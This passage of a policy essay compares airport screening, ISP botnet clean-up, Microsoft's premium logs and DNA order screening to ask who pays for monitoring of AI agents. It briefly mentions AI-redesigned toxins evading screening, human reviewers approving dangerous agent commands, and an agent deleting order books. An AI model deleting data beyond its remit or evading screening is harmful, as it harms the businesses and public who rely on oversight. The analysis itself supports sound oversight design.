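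Van Eeten and colleagues also found that large providers had slightly fewer infections per subscriber than smaller ones, possibly because they had automated more of the work. Many people in the industry had assumed that large providers behaved worse because nobody could risk blocking their traffic.

### Did national clean-up schemes work?

Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, set up schemes that passed lists of infected machines to internet providers and helped customers remove the malware. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) tested the schemes' effect on Conficker, a worm that began spreading through Windows computers in late 2008. Defenders soon took over the web addresses that infected machines contacted for instructions, so researchers could count the machines for years with little interference from the criminals behind the worm.

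Across 62 countries, the number of infections in the median country fell by 37% a year after peaking. Infections did not fall significantly faster in countries with national schemes. If the schemes did nothing, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large more than half the time (*p* = 0.54). Piracy rates and the general level of computing development explained 78% of the variation in how high infections peaked. In many countries, infected machines disappeared more slowly than people in general replaced the old versions of Windows.

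The result is weaker evidence against the schemes than it looks, because only a handful of countries had one and the test could easily miss a modest effect. Germany's centre opened in 2010, after much of the country's response to Conficker. Providers may also have ignored Conficker because the criminals had lost control of it. That would have been a mistake, since about 15% of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, also had Conficker (6% when Asghari and colleagues compared them day by day). Finland had run its own scheme since 2005 and had consistently low infection rates, but one country is too few to tell whether the scheme was the reason.

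In a more ambitious Dutch version, nine internet providers and two other organisations founded AbuseHUB, with some government funding, to collect reports of infected machines and pass them to its members. Dutch providers were already among the best in the world at dealing with infections. Van Eeten, Lone and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation*, found that AbuseHUB gave its members much better information, but couldn't tell whether its launch had sped up the clean-up.

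The evaluation found that providers outside the group were falling behind. Non-members' share of Dutch infections rose from about 20% in 2010 to 39%. If the number of infections in non-members' networks stayed level, members must have cut theirs by about 60%. The evaluation warned about free riders, providers that spend nothing on clean-up but benefit from the sector's better reputation, and urged the government to press them to join. British banks outside the voluntary refund code had similarly lagged.

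Even willing providers feared false alarms, so some used to wait until two independent sources reported the same machine before contacting its owner. This rule stopped nearly all clean-up, because an infected machine typically had less than a 1% chance of appearing in two sources at once. Providers also feared being liable if they told a customer exactly which tool to run and it damaged the computer, so they gave vaguer advice that customers found harder to follow.

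### A remedy that works but annoys customers

Besides sending a warning, a provider can quarantine an infected customer, cutting off most of their internet access until they deal with the problem. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) studied this with a European provider and 220 of its customers who had the Mirai malware on cameras, routers or other devices. In part of the study, they randomly assigned customers to quarantine, an email or no notice.

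Quarantine removed 92% of infections within 14 days. Emailing customers made no visible difference compared with not notifying them. Between 58% and 74% of infections went away even when customers received no notice, probably because this malware doesn't survive a restart, so quarantine added roughly 18 to 34 percentage points. Few customers caught the malware again. Many misunderstood the problem and scanned their PC for viruses when the infected device was a camera, but the infections still went away.

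The provider did not quarantine customers of its cheaper brand, who at most got an email, and never quarantined business or mobile customers. On a typical day, the reports it relied on also covered only about a tenth of the infected machines that the researchers could see by other means. Quarantine was very effective, but it therefore reached few of the infected machines. Çetin and colleagues expect it to be hard to extend because providers have so little to gain, and Noroozian's *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware* also describes it as costly and difficult to scale.

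The harm has recently begun to reach the providers themselves. In October 2025, Krebs on Security (2025) reported that 11 of the 20 largest sources of traffic in an attack by a botnet called Aisuru were US internet providers, with AT&T's customers contributing the most. Later that month, Krebs on Security (2025) described attacks so large that the outgoing traffic slowed or disrupted service for the providers' other customers. Those customers complain to their provider, which now has a commercial reason to act. If providers act without a new law, that will be evidence that firms neglected monitoring mainly because the harm fell on others.

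### Microsoft's premium logs and the 2023 intrusion

Cloud customers depend on logs to see who has accessed their accounts. In 2023, Microsoft sold some of the most useful logs only to customers on a higher tier.

On 15 June 2023, the US State Department noticed suspicious activity in its email. The next day, an alarm that its staff had built and named "Big Yellow Taxi" went off. According to ISACA's *Unlocking Lessons Learned From the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*, the alarm relied on records called MailItemsAccessed, which came only with Microsoft's premium audit product. The department told Microsoft, which began to investigate.

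The intruders, a group associated with China, got in with access tokens signed by a key Microsoft had generated. They reached the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, according to Industrial Cyber's *CSRB reports Microsoft Exchange breach by Storm-0558, urges security reforms*. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The State Department paid for the logs and for the staff who built the alarm, and the other victims benefited without sharing the cost. Some of them lacked the logs and could not have found the intruders in the same way. People who had written to the breached mailboxes were exposed too, and they had no say in which tier the recipient bought. The failure began with Microsoft's key, so customers had to pay Microsoft extra for the records that revealed its mistake.

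The US Cyber Safety Review Board, which conducted the official investigation, concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate (Schneier on Security, *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*, 2024). It blamed a corporate culture that gave too little priority to security investment, as Urgent Communications' *Microsoft Exchange state-linked hack entirely preventable, cyber review board finds* reports. Directions on Microsoft (2024), which advises the company's customers, said they should ask to receive all their log data without having to buy a premium product.

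By then Microsoft had already agreed to stop charging extra for these email records. In July 2023, a week after it disclosed the intrusion, it announced that it would include them and more than 30 other types of log in its standard tier. It also extended the standard storage period from 90 days to 180. No law required these changes. Microsoft made them because of public embarrassment and pressure from the US government, one of its largest customers. A small firm that had complained about the same charge a year earlier would probably not have persuaded Microsoft to drop it.

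Free logs protect people only if someone reads them, and most customers may not. Congress's audit office reported in December 2023 that 20 of 23 federal agencies had missed a deadline for keeping required security logs. Seventeen were still at the lowest rating, "not effective". The agencies gave a lack of staff as one reason. In January 2025 the US government's cybersecurity agency published a guide to using Microsoft's newly free logs, which suggests that many organisations needed help with them.

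The State Department had a security team that could write its own alerts, but the wholesaler would have nobody to look at the same records.

### Who checks an order for DNA?

Researchers can buy DNA by sending a company the sequence they want. A few sequences could help someone build a dangerous virus or toxin, so a careful seller compares each order with a list of dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. The seller pays for these checks, but if it lets a dangerous order through, nearly all the victims will be people with no connection to the company.

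Many DNA sellers screen their orders, even though doing so rarely seems worth the money. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, requires its members to screen both orders and customers. By a common estimate, those members hold about 80% of the market. This is probably the best example in the four markets of firms protecting outsiders without being legally required to. Sellers may fear that a single disaster would ruin the whole industry, or that governments would regulate them if they didn't act first.

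DNA sellers can screen orders with free software from two non-profits, SecureDNA and IBBIS. Their remaining costs are largely expert time and lost business. When the software flags an order, a biologist may have to decide whether it is harmless, and the customer may buy from a rival instead of waiting. As DNA gets cheaper, each review takes up a larger share of the order's price. A $10 review, for example, would be 2% of a $500 order but 20% of a $50 one.

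Coverage of 80% also protects people less than it seems to, because a buyer with bad intentions can look for a seller in the other 20%. Screening sometimes fails even at the sellers that do it. In a test reported in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 of them sent the fragments. The sales were legal and no single fragment was dangerous, but the test shows that a company's promise to screen is little evidence of what its screening catches.

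Screening software also goes out of date. In 2025, Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the redesigned toxins most likely to work. A seller that screened only to meet a certification requirement would have had little reason to install the update.

The rules on screening DNA orders have been weak and unstable. The United States published voluntary guidance in 2010. Under a 2024 federal framework, researchers with federal money were supposed to buy only from companies that stated they screened, but the framework didn't cover other buyers. In May 2025, a presidential order called for a revised or new framework within 90 days, and the deadline passed without one. Britain issued voluntary guidance in October 2024, and the European Commission proposed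 a legal duty to screen in December 2025. At the start of 2026, none of the three had a law in force that required every seller to screen.

The federal framework gave careful sellers an advantage in a large part of the market, so a company that skipped screening could lose sales instead of gaining them. A government could do the same with AI by buying agents only from providers that keep monitoring on. But the framework relied on sellers' own statements, and the 1918 influenza test shows that such statements may be unreliable.

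### The four cases compared

| | Airport screening | Infected computers | Cloud logs | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid at first | Airlines | Internet providers | Customers who bought the premium tier | Sellers |
| Who else was at risk | Other airlines' passengers, people on the ground | Websites and people that botnets attacked | Other customers, people who wrote to them | The general public |
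| How well it worked | Screeners missed about 20% of easy test objects in 1987 | One large provider contacted at most about one infected customer in 40 each month | One customer's alarm exposed an intrusion into 22 organisations | About 80% of the market promised to screen, but 36 of 38 companies filled disguised orders |
| What changed | Government took over; passengers and taxpayers paid | National schemes shared data and helped customers | Microsoft made the logs free | US framework steered federally funded buyers to sellers that screen |
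| What followed | Better pay, lower turnover, still poor results in tests | No visible effect on Conficker; quarantine worked where a provider used it | More access, but many agencies still kept poor logs | The government ordered a replacement within days of the framework taking effect |

Changing who paid helped most with things that money buys directly, such as wages and access to logs, and much less with detection. Quarantine, the clearest success in the table, worked because it made the problem impossible for the customer to ignore.

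### Which features carry over to AI

In all four markets, and in the wholesaler's case, the payer gains little from monitoring, and firms vary widely in how much they do. The best internet providers and DNA sellers did far more than their own losses would justify, as Anthropic did when it adopted a storage rule that it expected to lose customers over. But outsiders can't rely on every firm to act like the best ones.

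Gaps in monitoring matter more when the harm is deliberate. An attacker can pick the least careful airport, DNA seller or AI provider, so 80% coverage may stop far fewer than 80% of attacks. Accidents involve no such choice, so if firms that run 80% of the risky agents kept an effective check on, they would prevent about 80% of the accidents that the check could stop. Voluntary monitoring is therefore more promising against accidents, such as deleted order books, than against biological weapons.

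Infected machines were concentrated in the networks of 50 internet providers, and the market for hosted AI models is similarly concentrated, with three providers supplying most of it. A government can regulate a few large firms much more easily than thousands of deployers, which favours rules for providers. The comparison doesn't hold for downloaded models or for checks that only the deployer can set up.

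Airport screening relied on bored people who almost never saw a real weapon. An AI classifier doesn't get bored, so the turnover and vigilance problems apply only to the human part of AI monitoring, but they apply quite strongly there, given that Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. As a remedy, the FAA was introducing a system that projected images of weapons onto screeners' X-ray monitors during ordinary work and recorded whether they noticed. This would also suit the human reviewers in AI monitoring well. An AI provider could mix invented alerts with real ones, and an insurer or inspector could ask for the results.

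Such tests are harder to design for AI agents, because a gun in a bag is a threat on any flight, while a command that deletes 10,000 orders might be an attack or a routine clean-up. The tester and whoever marks the answers would both need to know the wholesaler's business well enough to tell the difference.

Every US airline had to screen its passengers, so none could attract customers by skipping the checks. But an internet provider that quarantines customers, or a DNA seller that delays orders, can lose business to less careful rivals, and so can an AI provider.

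Speed is the largest difference between these cases and AI monitoring. An internet provider can take two weeks to clean up an infected camera and still prevent most of the later attacks, and the State Department's logs were valuable even though the intruders were already inside. Markets where people find the harm afterwards therefore tell us little about whether monitoring will prevent a deletion as fast as the one at PocketOS.
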